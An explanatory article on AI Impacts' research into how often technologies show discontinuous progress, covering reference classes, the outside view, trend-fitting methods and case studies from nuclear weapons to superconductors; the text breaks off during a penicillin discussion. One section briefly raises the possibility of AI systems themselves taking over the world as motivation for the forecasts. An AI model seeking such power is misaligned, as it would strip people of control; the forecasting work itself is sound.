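# Reference classes for estimating how often technologies show discontinuous progress

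## What a base rate of sudden progress is for

Most technologies improve in small steps, so their past progress is a fair guide to what comes next. Occasionally, a single advance takes a technology far beyond what its past progress suggested. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how often this happens so they can make a first estimate of the chance that it will happen with AI, before considering what is special about AI. This frequency is called the base rate, and the group of cases used to calculate it is called the reference class.

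Explosives made a large jump in progress, while particle accelerators improved without one. Before 1945, a kilogram of explosive matched the blast of at most about three kilograms of TNT. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that did much of the early work on this question, found that the atomic bomb Fat Man represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2015) guessed that the jump happened because matter stores about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy by weight. Particle accelerators, which drive charged particles to very high speeds, improved exponentially. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) found no step worth more than ten years of earlier progress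 in any of the three measures it checked, which included the energy of the particles and the energy available when they collide.

Whether progress looks sudden depends on what one measures. The same bomb looks unremarkable when measured by the cost of its explosive energy. AI Impacts put the marginal cost of an early nuclear weapon at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, against some $10,500 for a ton of TNT. The evidence is weak, since the TNT price leaves out the casing and everything else needed to make a bomb, but it doesn't point to a leap in value for money. A claim about sudden progress therefore always needs a metric, which is the quantity used to measure progress, and a trend, which is the past course of that metric extended forward to give an expectation. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a metric at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend, and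 a large discontinuity puts it at least a hundred years ahead. A smooth case is a technology or trend that someone has examined over a stated period without finding any discontinuity. Accelerators are a smooth case on all three metrics.

### Jumps, fast growth and changes of slope

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. Accelerator energies multiplied over the decades but stayed close to one exponential curve, so a physicist could have roughly predicted the next machine's energy by extending the curve. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *will ai undergo discontinuous progress*, makes the same distinction between a discontinuous arrival of advanced AI and a fast, continuous one. Its example is world economic output over the past 10,000 years, which fits a hyperbola, a curve on which the growth rate keeps rising. Plotted over that span, the growth of the last two centuries looks almost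 vertical, but a hyperbola has no break before the point where it goes to infinity.

A lasting change of slope is harder to distinguish from a jump, because the two often occur together. In 1987 the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress at once. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft raised the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress, and the annual improvement increased from 16 to 129 miles per hour. The first jet-propelled car was not itself a discontinuity in land speed, but soon after it the record began to climb by 164 miles per hour a year instead of 1.8.

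After a jump, a metric may return to its old rate of progress and stay a fixed number of years ahead of the old trend, whereas a lasting increase in the rate widens the lead every year. A count of discontinuities includes the 1987 superconductor as one jump, worth 140 years of progress at the old rate, but leaves out the steeper climb that followed. A technology that only doubled or tripled its pace might count as smooth. A low base rate of jumps is therefore compatible with a lot of rapid and disruptive change.

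AI Impacts also excludes the moment when a metric first rises above zero. When the Xootr company made its first scooter, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by the usual calculation. Every metric that starts at zero has such a jump, so these jumps would dominate the count if they were included.

### The estimate as a fraction

The frequency of discontinuities is a fraction whose numerator is the number of jumps found. The denominator accounts for every technology examined, including those that progressed smoothly, and the years over which researchers could have seen a jump in each.

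To estimate the chance of a jump in the next 20 years, a forecaster needs to know how many years of history the sample covers, as well as how many jumps it contains. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher examines 40 technologies and finds four discontinuities, or one for every ten technologies. If the record for each technology covers 50 years, the sample contains 2,000 years in which a jump could have appeared. The yearly rate is then 0.2 percent, and the chance of a jump in one technology over 20 years is about 4 percent. If each record covers 500 years, the same four discontinuities give a yearly rate of 0.02 percent and a 20-year chance of about 0.4 percent.

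Errors can enter through both the numerator and the denominator of a base rate. A lenient definition of a jump inflates the numerator. A researcher who reads only about famous inventions will find few cases of smooth progress, so the estimated rate will be too high. Including long stretches of early history can lower the rate. AI Impacts cautions that its own figure for discontinuities per year depends heavily on how many thousands of years of poor data one includes at the start of a series.

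### The outside view

The advice to start from a frequency and only then look at the details of the case comes from the psychology of judgment. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how he learned it. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, but the book took another eight. After collecting the estimates, he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished, and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote his own optimistic estimate a few minutes earlier, but it had not occurred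 to him that it was relevant.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's way of forecasting the inside view, since it worked from the plan and the chapters already written. Fox's answer was an example of what they called the outside view, which works from the record of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers in general tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. *The outside view*, a textbook chapter on the method, mentions its use for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail, and notes that in its simplest form the forecast for a project is the average outcome of similar projects.

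For Kahneman, the base rate gives a baseline prediction, which a forecaster should use when they know only the category and adjust when they know more. Someone guessing the height of a woman from New York should start with the average for women in the city, then guess higher if told that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. AI Impacts planned to use its results in the same way, taking the prevalence of past discontinuities as a baseline and adjusting it for any evidence specific to AI.

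Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in that one case a fluke, and he recommends the method on the condition that the reference class is "properly chosen". Fox's class met the condition rather well, because its teams had the same job and were at the same stage. A class that holds bridges, books and bombs is much looser. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' later count of discontinuities, complained in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had begun to call all sorts of reasoning an outside view, and he proposed replacing the term with more precise ones. A base rate of discontinuities fits the term's original meaning, which he lists as reference class forecasting.

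### One case, many classes

The difficulty behind Kahneman's condition is what philosophers call the reference class problem. It arises when a case belongs to several classes with different rates, and none of these classes lies inside another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo at which 99 percent of the crowd got in without paying, but only 10 percent of the Boy Scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred, who was there, is both a Canadian and a former Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99, 33 or 10 percent, depending on which class is used, and there is no record of other Canadian Scouts to settle which one to use. Roth and Tolbert adapt their definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" (2007) that the problem affects every leading interpretation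 of probability, including those that do not equate probability with frequency.

Narrowing the class does not solve the problem. An insurer who wants to know whether a client, Alice, will die within the year cannot compare her only with people identical to her in every respect, because there are none. As Roth and Tolbert explain, the insurer has to include people who differ from her to have enough to count, and there are many ways to choose them.

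AI is in Alice's position. It is a technology, a kind of software, a product of research, and possibly a replacement for human labour on an unprecedented scale. No past technology shares all of these features, and each feature alone suggests a different reference class. The choice of class can change the base rate a lot. When AI Impacts sorted its trends by type of metric, it found discontinuities in 13 of the 16 that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and in two of the six that came closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day. Both shares are too high to apply elsewhere, because the researchers had picked these trends because they suspected jumps, and six trends are very few. But a forecaster can describe AI by either type of metric, and would start from a different base rate with each.

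Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution, but it is of little help here. When two statistical models each make predictions about thousands of people, researchers can check the cases where the models disagree against the many outcomes and show that at least one model needs correction. Whether AI will jump on its way to human-level ability is much closer to a single prediction, and they hold that the problem remains for single predictions.

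### Why AI forecasters want the figure

If AI improves along its trend, governments, companies and researchers can see roughly what is coming and adapt. A jump would leave them less time to do so. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) links a discontinuity on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) to three possible outcomes: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everybody else; a single deployment of a system that matters more than all the others; and other very sudden and surprising events. The first two arguably require a large discontinuity, so the case for preparing for them depends on how likely such a discontinuity is.

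The underlying question for Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, was whether advanced AI could let a small group of people, or AI systems themselves, take over the world. She thought this was possible without a step change in anything, but less likely. Whether progress is likely to be sudden also affects what is worth studying. AI Impacts reasoned that if a jump is plausible, more research should go into how to prepare for one or get warning of it, and less into when present trends will reach human level.

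### The bounty of 2015 and the claim of 2018

AI Impacts began by collecting examples of sudden progress. Its grant summary, published by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that funds work on AI risk, describes a plan to check whether AI was likely to see sudden jumps "by looking for jumps in other areas of technological progress". In August 2015, *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) announced that the project would pay for examples. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported the offer to general readers and said the motive was to have time to adapt.

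AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for each good example of abrupt technological progress. The project then knew of two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. Entrants had to send a paragraph of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", with sources that would probably include a series of measurements over time. The reward was higher for bigger changes, ideally more than 20 times normal annual progress, and for sharper ones, ideally completed in under a year. The judges also preferred broad metrics, and were much less interested in rapid uptake of one version of a program than of a whole category of software. Another example as good as nuclear weapons would have earned about $500. The offer closed in November 2016. It paid nothing for examples of steady progress, so it could add to the numerator of a base rate but not to the denominator.

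In February 2018 AI Impacts concluded that discontinuities of more than about ten years seemed to be rare "in technological progress on natural and desirable metrics". The phrase "natural and desirable" excludes metrics contrived to contain a jump, metrics so narrow that a single product launch moves them, and metrics nobody is trying to improve (AI Impacts's example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns). The claim rested on about five verified examples. Several other cases looked likely, and the investigation was unfinished. The documented jumps came from nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes.

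On this basis AI Impacts called the base rate for all technologies "extremely low", and the wiki copy of the same article, last updated in May 2020, keeps the phrase. By then the project had found 63 events that produced a discontinuity of ten years or more. Both statements can be true, because the project searched where jumps seemed likely. But the 2018 article doesn't give the number of technologies examined or the total number of years. The number of technologies matters because five jumps would make discontinuities very rare among several thousand technologies but common among twenty.

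## How a jump is measured against the earlier trend

Bridge spans are measured in feet and superconducting temperatures in kelvin, so counting jumps across technologies requires a common unit. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the number of years by which an advance arrived ahead of the earlier trend.

### From an advance to a number of years

The researcher first chooses a metric, since a single invention can affect many. A cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might raise the amount ginned per day or per worker, lower the cost of ginning, or change the number of injuries. AI Impacts's choice of metrics depended heavily on which historical figures it could find. For each date, it recorded the best performance it was confident of, so it recorded an uncertain value of 10 to 12 as 10.

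The researcher then defines the earlier trend by choosing a starting year and a shape, usually a straight line (the same gain every year) or an exponential (the same percentage gain every year). The trend need not start with the oldest record. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, someone judging an advance in 1992 might start the trend in 1967. The past rate is the average rate of progress between the start of the trend and the last record before the advance. AI Impacts does not fit a line through the points in between. It also leaves out any advance with fewer than two earlier records, because there is no trend to compare it with.

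For a straight-line trend, the calculation is:

years ahead = (new value − previous value) ÷ past gain per year − years since the previous value

Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the development is 95 years ahead of the trend. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithm of each value.

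The George Washington Bridge, which opened between New York and New Jersey in 1931, has a main span (the distance between two supports) of 3,501 feet. The previous record, set in 1929, was 1,850 feet. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* treats progress since 1826 as a straight line. The record rose from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, or about 12.4 feet a year. The new bridge added 1,651 feet at once, which would have taken almost 134 years at that rate. Two years had passed since the previous record, so the bridge was about 132 years ahead of the trend. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge* also describes the span as virtually double that of its largest predecessor.

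Because the researcher subtracts the years that have passed, catching up after a pause does not count as a jump. If a metric that normally gains 2 units a year stands still for a century and then gains 200 units in a day, it is zero years ahead of the trend. When the Washington Monument became the tallest structure ever built in 1884, it was about 9 metres taller than the previous record holder. Structures had grown so slowly since prehistory that 9 metres equalled nearly 680 years of progress, but the old record had stood for 573 years, so the monument was only 106 years ahead. The rule makes sense for judging whether a metric has overtaken its long-run trend, but it is less suited to judging surprise, since people who had seen no progress for a century would hardly expect a hundred years' worth in a day.

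AI Impacts also excludes first appearances, such as the first Xootr scooter, and thinks little is lost by doing so. If a new kind of product matters, it should improve some broader metric that people were already measuring. The first aeroplane set a starting value of about 40 feet for the width of flying machines, which few people cared about, but people did care about the speed of ocean crossings, and ships had already left a long record of those. AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad metrics, in which case the exclusion could hide some important jumps.

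### Ten years, a hundred years, and "robust"

AI Impacts classes a jump that is ten to a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend as a moderate discontinuity, and a bigger jump as a large one. Where progress has been slow, even a small improvement can cross these thresholds. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest structure then standing, at 153 metres, when the next tallest was 151 metres. At the average rate of growth since 10,000 BC, those two metres put it 138 years ahead, which makes it a large discontinuity.

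By contrast, when a technology improves quickly, even a large jump may equal only a few years of progress at the earlier rate. A metric that doubles every year must be about a thousand times higher than expected to be ten years ahead of the trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found progress in computer chess so smooth that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stood out, though the jump was far too small to count as a discontinuity.

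A jump can also measure as a large number of years because the earlier trend is poorly established. On his second voyage, in 1493, Columbus crossed the Atlantic at 5.8 knots, much faster than on his first. AI Impacts measured this as a jump of 1,465 years. But crossing times vary, his crew had gained experience, and this time they knew their destination was there. With a longer history of crossings, his first voyage would probably not have held the record.

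To separate such cases from clear departures, Grace judged by eye, without a statistical test, whether each new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of the trend. She called those that did robust discontinuities, and required a bigger jump where the trend was more ambiguous. Fifteen of the 63 events qualified. One was the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres tall when the earlier record was 13. The Meidum Pyramid broke the record again a few decades later and was more than a thousand years ahead by the formula, but Grace excluded it because it was unclear after Djoser what to expect next. She thought further checking might change one or two entries on her list, and said she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

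AI Impacts measured eight discontinuities in the record for longest bridge span, and five of them remained when the researchers tried a few other straight lines for the earlier trend. Grace was stricter and regarded only the George Washington Bridge as clearly out of line with the past. The record is so uneven that a bridge could be ahead of several reasonable trend lines and still be unsurprising.

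Missing records can also create false jumps, since steady progress looks sudden if nobody recorded the middle of it. The supersonic airliner Concorde set a transatlantic record of 1,035 knots in 1973, 19 years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts had found no records for the preceding fifteen years. It could partly check the result against the subsonic record, which an aircraft of a 1965 design set in 1979 at a much lower speed than Concorde's. Even if someone had flown at that lower speed in 1965, Concorde would still have been around twenty years ahead. An unknown earlier supersonic crossing could still overturn the result.

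### Choosing the shape of the trend

The George Washington Bridge is 132 years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend is a straight line starting in 1826. An exponential through the same records of 1826 and 1929 puts it about 54 years ahead, so it is no longer a large discontinuity. A straight line starting with the oldest span in the data, 105 feet in 27 BC, puts it more than 1,800 years ahead. The three results differ only because of the trend line, since the bridge and the record it broke are the same in each.

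AI Impacts limited this freedom with a few working rules. Its researchers assumed trends were linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and usually didn't search for better-fitting curves. They treated a trend as linear if it did not bend upward, and leaned towards an exponential in ambiguous cases. When progress seemed to have sped up, they waited for two jumps in a row before adopting the faster rate, and began the new trend at the third point. These rules make the results more consistent, but the researcher still has to judge when a curve bends and when a new period has begun.

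Warship size is the clearest example of how much the shape of the assumed trend matters. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the largest British warships from 1637 to 1876. It measures them by tonnage, an estimate of cargo capacity based on length and width, and by displacement, which is the ship's weight. It treats the trend as linear up to around 1800 and exponential after that. Measured against this trend, tonnage shows eleven jumps and displacement six. The biggest jump in both came in 1860 from HMS Warrior, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls. It was 77 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and 59 years ahead in displacement.

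Measured against a hyperbolic trend, none of these ships was more than ten years ahead. The researchers noticed that one divided by the cube of tonnage fell in nearly a straight line over time. If that line continued, it would reach zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage would become infinite. The curve predicts ships of every size by that date, so no ship can be ahead of it by more than the years remaining until then. Warrior's lead shrinks from 77 years to nine, but nine years was about the largest lead possible for a ship in 1860.

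The earlier ships are better evidence for the hyperbola. HMS Queen, in 1839, was 41 years ahead of the exponential and about eight years ahead of the hyperbola. The predicted date of infinite size was still decades away, so a bigger lead over the hyperbola was possible. The ship also used no dramatically new technology, as one might expect if the navy was following an accelerating trend. However, the researchers chose this curve after seeing the data and had no explanation for why ships would follow it. A hyperbola based on tonnage instead of its cube still leaves Warrior more than 35 years ahead. Eleven jumps is probably too many for this record, but the count of zero depends on a curve that was bound to fail within a few years.

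The same difficulty affects the SS Great Eastern, a passenger ship launched in 1858 that was about six times larger by volume than any other ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the Great Eastern with the trend for navy ships. This was somewhat justified, because the largest ship in the world three years earlier, the liner RMS Persia, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warship. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend in tonnage and 407 in displacement, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend. Even a ship ten times larger could not have been further ahead of the hyperbolic trend at the time, so the smaller figures don't show that the Great Eastern was close to it.

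Later ships suggest a figure in between. No ship was longer than the Great Eastern until 1899, and none had a greater gross tonnage until 1901. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere put the discontinuity in ship length at about 40 years. Shipbuilders needed about four decades to make progress that would have taken them some four centuries at the navy's earlier rate. The number of years a jump is ahead of the trend reflects the old pace of progress and does not predict how long rivals will take to catch up. A jump in size also does not imply a jump in usefulness. According to Grace, the Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years.

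For land speed, using a more detailed trend creates jumps instead of removing them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found no discontinuities when it treated the whole history as one straight line, but found four when it divided the history into several. These jumps, all made by cars with turbojet engines, were equal to 12, 13, 25 and 13 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising very slowly just before the jet cars arrived, so a forecaster who relied on those years would have expected little further progress. The average rate over the whole history was higher, and the jet cars were not far ahead of the trend based on it. Grace thought there was some case for relying on the recent trend because it was so well defined, but she considered the change in the rate of progress more fundamental than any of the jumps.

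Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* looks at record times for travelling around the world and similarly concludes that whether a point is a discontinuity depends on the model used to extrapolate the past. Some disagreements about sudden progress are about which model to use. For example, someone who accepts the hyperbola and counts such growth as continuous, as *will ai undergo discontinuous progress* does, would say that the navy's ships show no jump.

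### When the metric makes the jump

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, averaging 106 knots. The fastest ocean liner had averaged about 26 knots in 1909, and liners had been gaining roughly 0.22 knots a year since 1841. AI Impacts calculated that the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend in transatlantic passenger speed.

Aeroplane speed itself made no such jump that year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one discontinuity between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Transatlantic speed jumped because an aeroplane could not set a record for the crossing until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the ocean at that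 speed, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Instead, aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, and when their range became sufficient, one flight added all of that progress to it.

Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in the speed of sending a military payload across the Atlantic. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. Grace roughly calculates that it needs to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest point. The fastest aircraft in the data for this metric had averaged 288 knots. Unless aircraft became much faster first, any missile with enough range would therefore be hundreds of years ahead of the trend. Grace thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted this jump by watching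 rocket speeds, which were rising faster than aircraft speeds. The jump in the metric was real and had military consequences, but it came from steady progress in rockets, which the metric did not include until 1957.

The size of the jump for the first transatlantic telegraph cable depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts measured the speed of sending 140 characters, and by that measure the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend for ships, one of the largest jumps in the collection. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and Grace notes that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. A metric based on long documents might therefore show no progress at all.

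### Describing the past or forecasting from it

After choosing a metric, an analyst still has to decide what evidence to use. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Rick Korzekwa, 2020) distinguishes between describing how a technology progressed, using all the evidence now available, and asking how well a forecaster at the time would have predicted that progress. The two approaches give much the same answer when the earlier trend was clear.

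Linear and exponential trends give different answers for the 1919 flight. At the time, the record of steamship crossings could have been either, but later crossings showed that it was linear. Korzekwa suggests that, knowing this, one might say steamships would have needed 500 years to match the aeroplane. A forecaster who had expected exponential progress would have been wrong by much less. An exponential through the liner records of 1841 and 1909 puts the flight only about 100 years ahead, compared with 351 years on a straight line through the same records.

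Forecasters also lacked much of the data that researchers have since collected. Builders and engineers in different parts of the world set records for bridge spans, building heights and altitude, and Korzekwa doubts that anyone at the time knew all of them. Governments also kept some progress secret. When the United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945, plausibly no one knew the state of both the American and the German programmes.

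In other cases, people at the time had useful information that the earlier trend didn't capture. The 1858 telegraph cable worked very badly and failed after about a month. Its replacement in 1866 was so much better that AI Impacts measured a further jump of 1,335 years, but the new cable performed about as well as a typical high-performance cable of its day. A forecaster in the early 1860s would have asked when investors would pay for another attempt and how long it would take to get a normal cable working. Korzekwa thinks the extrapolated trend might still have been worth considering, but these questions would have mattered more.

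The frequency of surprise seems more useful for forecasting AI, since nobody can yet check today's trends against what comes later. It could be lower than the frequency of measured discontinuities, because informed people could have foreseen some of them, or higher, because forecasters often had worse data. Korzekwa agrees that good answers to the forecasting question might be more valuable, but gives several reasons the project concentrated on description. To simulate a forecast, researchers would have to guess, for example, what somebody would have predicted about weapons just before the invention of nuclear bombs, and other people would find such guesses hard to check. They would also have to study each technology's circumstances closely, which makes it harder to compare technologies. A description can also serve other projects, and researchers can later use it to test which forecasting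 methods would have worked.

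## The AI Impacts search for suspected jumps

AI Impacts applied this method mainly to technologies that somebody already suspected of jumping. Between 2015 and 2019, its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions. Some came through the bounty, and others came from personal contacts or from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes and noted what the graphs were about. They found more candidates while checking the first ones.

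AI Impacts then looked for data on each suggestion in turn, often using several related metrics. It favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which clear data was easy to find. It avoided metrics that nobody cares about and those very similar to one already known to jump.

AI Impacts chose cases without a formal procedure. It wanted to learn roughly how easy it is to find large discontinuities, and in what situations they arise. Measuring their frequency in a well-defined class of metrics would have been hard, because good data is rarely available. The sample therefore favours technologies that struck people as abrupt and that left good records. By April 2020, the researchers had finished examining 21 areas of technology, such as bridge spans and explosives, and 38 trends within them. Around fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

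### What the search found

AI Impacts reports the results in four overlapping categories. The figures for "any" discontinuity include all the others.

| | Any | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |

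Discontinuities were concentrated in certain trends. Of the 20 trends that had one, 14 had at least two. Eighteen trends had none at all.

Grace judged only 20 of the 88 discontinuities robust. In ten of the trends, the researchers' best guess about the shape of past progress switched between linear and exponential as data accumulated. All ten had discontinuities, compared with about half of the twenty trends where the guess didn't change. Some of the 88 discontinuities therefore probably result from a poorly fitted trend line.

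The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can affect several metrics. Ten events produced the large robust discontinuities, another five produced robust ones of ten to a hundred years, and the other 48 produced only non-robust ones.

### The ten events

| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
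| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
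| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These ten events account for 14 discontinuities because the Pyramid of Djoser counts in three trends for structure height, the Great Eastern in two for ship size, and the 1919 flight in two for Atlantic crossings. Four of the ten events involve speed across the Atlantic, and the 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity belong to nine of the 21 areas. The 38 trends therefore carry less information than 38 unrelated technologies would. The share with a large robust discontinuity is 32 percent when counting trends and 43 percent when counting areas.

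Several of the events happened largely because one builder or government had unusual aims. The Paris Gun, which German forces used in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 25 miles up. It carried a small payload, needed frequent new barrels and could hit only targets the size of a city, but this was acceptable because its purpose was to damage Parisian morale. Grace thinks such a gun may have been feasible for some time without anyone thinking it worth building. In that case, the jump in altitude reflects a change in people's aims more than in their technical ability.

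The Great Eastern seems to have existed because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant steamship would be a good idea. The ship later laid the second telegraph cable. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866, and Grace suspects that his persistence made fast transatlantic messages possible years earlier. But he would have had little effect on the size of the jump, since almost any working cable was far faster than a ship for a short message.

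The George Washington Bridge depended on a new theory. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, assumed that a long suspended deck needs less stiffening for its length because its own weight steadies it. The finished span was about 350 times as long as it was thick, while the usual ratio was 60. But Grace is not sure why the bridge was such an outlier, and notes that the busy crossing between New York and New Jersey may have been unusually worth paying for.

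### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the mass of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of the explosive. According to Grace, this factor rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, and early nuclear weapons then raised it to around 4,500. The comparison slightly understates the change because AI Impacts used the weight of the whole bomb for Fat Man but only the weight of the explosive for conventional weapons.

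The figure of about 7,000 years assumes exponential progress since gunpowder, the earliest known explosive. A straight line gives more than 3,000 years, and so does an exponential that leaves gunpowder out. The size of the jump depends on the trend line, but it is far above the hundred-year threshold on any reasonable one. The researchers also verified that no explosive before Fat Man was more effective than hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive in their data. Their list of earlier explosives was incomplete, but a missing entry would therefore matter only if it changed the trend, which they thought unlikely.

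Progress continued after the jump. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as potent as TNT.

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that could be related to the jump. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy. They also required a sharp rise in spending, and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Scientists realised late that the weapons were possible, when building them was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. According to Grace, most physicists came to think them plausible only in about 1939, six years before the first bombs. Finally, a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material, below which the chain reaction does not sustain itself.

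At face value, AI Impacts favours Grace's explanation that the jump was so large because of the gap between nuclear and chemical energy, rather than the critical mass, which people often cite. It would expect a similar jump in energy storage if people start storing energy in nuclear instead of chemical form, and such storage need not involve an explosion. One case can't show which of the four features matter in general, and most of them are hard to recognise before the event.

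### The superconductor of 1987

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance when cooled below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (about -269°C). Researchers then found materials that worked at gradually higher temperatures. In 1957 physicists developed BCS theory to explain the effect, and others thought it ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

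In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity at 35 kelvin in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Earlier researchers had concentrated on metal alloys, and the material was surprising mainly because theory seemed to rule it out. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* measures the discovery as a jump of 26 years. Grace does not count the jump as robust, because the earlier record was uneven.

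The big jump came the next year from a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, which superconducts at 93 kelvin. At the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the gain of 58 kelvin put it 140 years ahead of the trend. A third ceramic reached 105 kelvin later in 1987, and by 1988 the record was around 125.

Bednorz and Müller won a Nobel Prize for the 1986 discovery, which opened up the family of materials but was only a modest step in temperature. Grace wonders why researchers found the least surprising member of the family first. She guesses that the family had many unsurprising members, and that a material becomes famous only if somebody finds it before the more exciting ones.

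Progress was faster after 1986 but very uneven. AI Impacts counted a 27-year plateau in the record from 1988, although its case study also cites a material that passed 130 kelvin in 1993. Extrapolating from the two years after the first ceramic would have greatly overestimated later progress.

Superconductors fit a wider pattern. At a glance, Grace saw a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the link is real, a jump suggests that further fast progress is likely. But she did not measure this carefully, and the method may create some of the association. When a metric begins to climb more steeply, its next few points are by definition ahead of the old trend. If the old trend was slow, they can easily be ten years ahead, enough to count as a discontinuity.

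Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors both followed major changes in basic science, but such changes may not usually cause jumps. Grace found a list with about 70 twentieth-century scientific developments of similar importance, and many fewer than 70 immediately gave people a new capability. The list included penicillin, for which the researchers found no discontinuity.

### Famous inventions and smooth trends

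AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years of progress in reducing American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, even though penicillin is reputed to have transformed treatment of the disease. Deaths did fall quickly around the 1940s, but the largest single drop, around 1940, was worth five years of earlier progress. The researchers found this timing strange, because as late as June 1942 the United States had made only enough penicillin to treat ten patients. They allowed that they might have misunderstood something. A national campaign against syphilis that the US Surgeon General launched in 1938 may have contributed to the drop.

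Penicillin's advantage was that nearly every patient could finish the course, which took about eight days. The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 percent of those who completed it, compared with about 85 percent for penicillin in its first years. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose.

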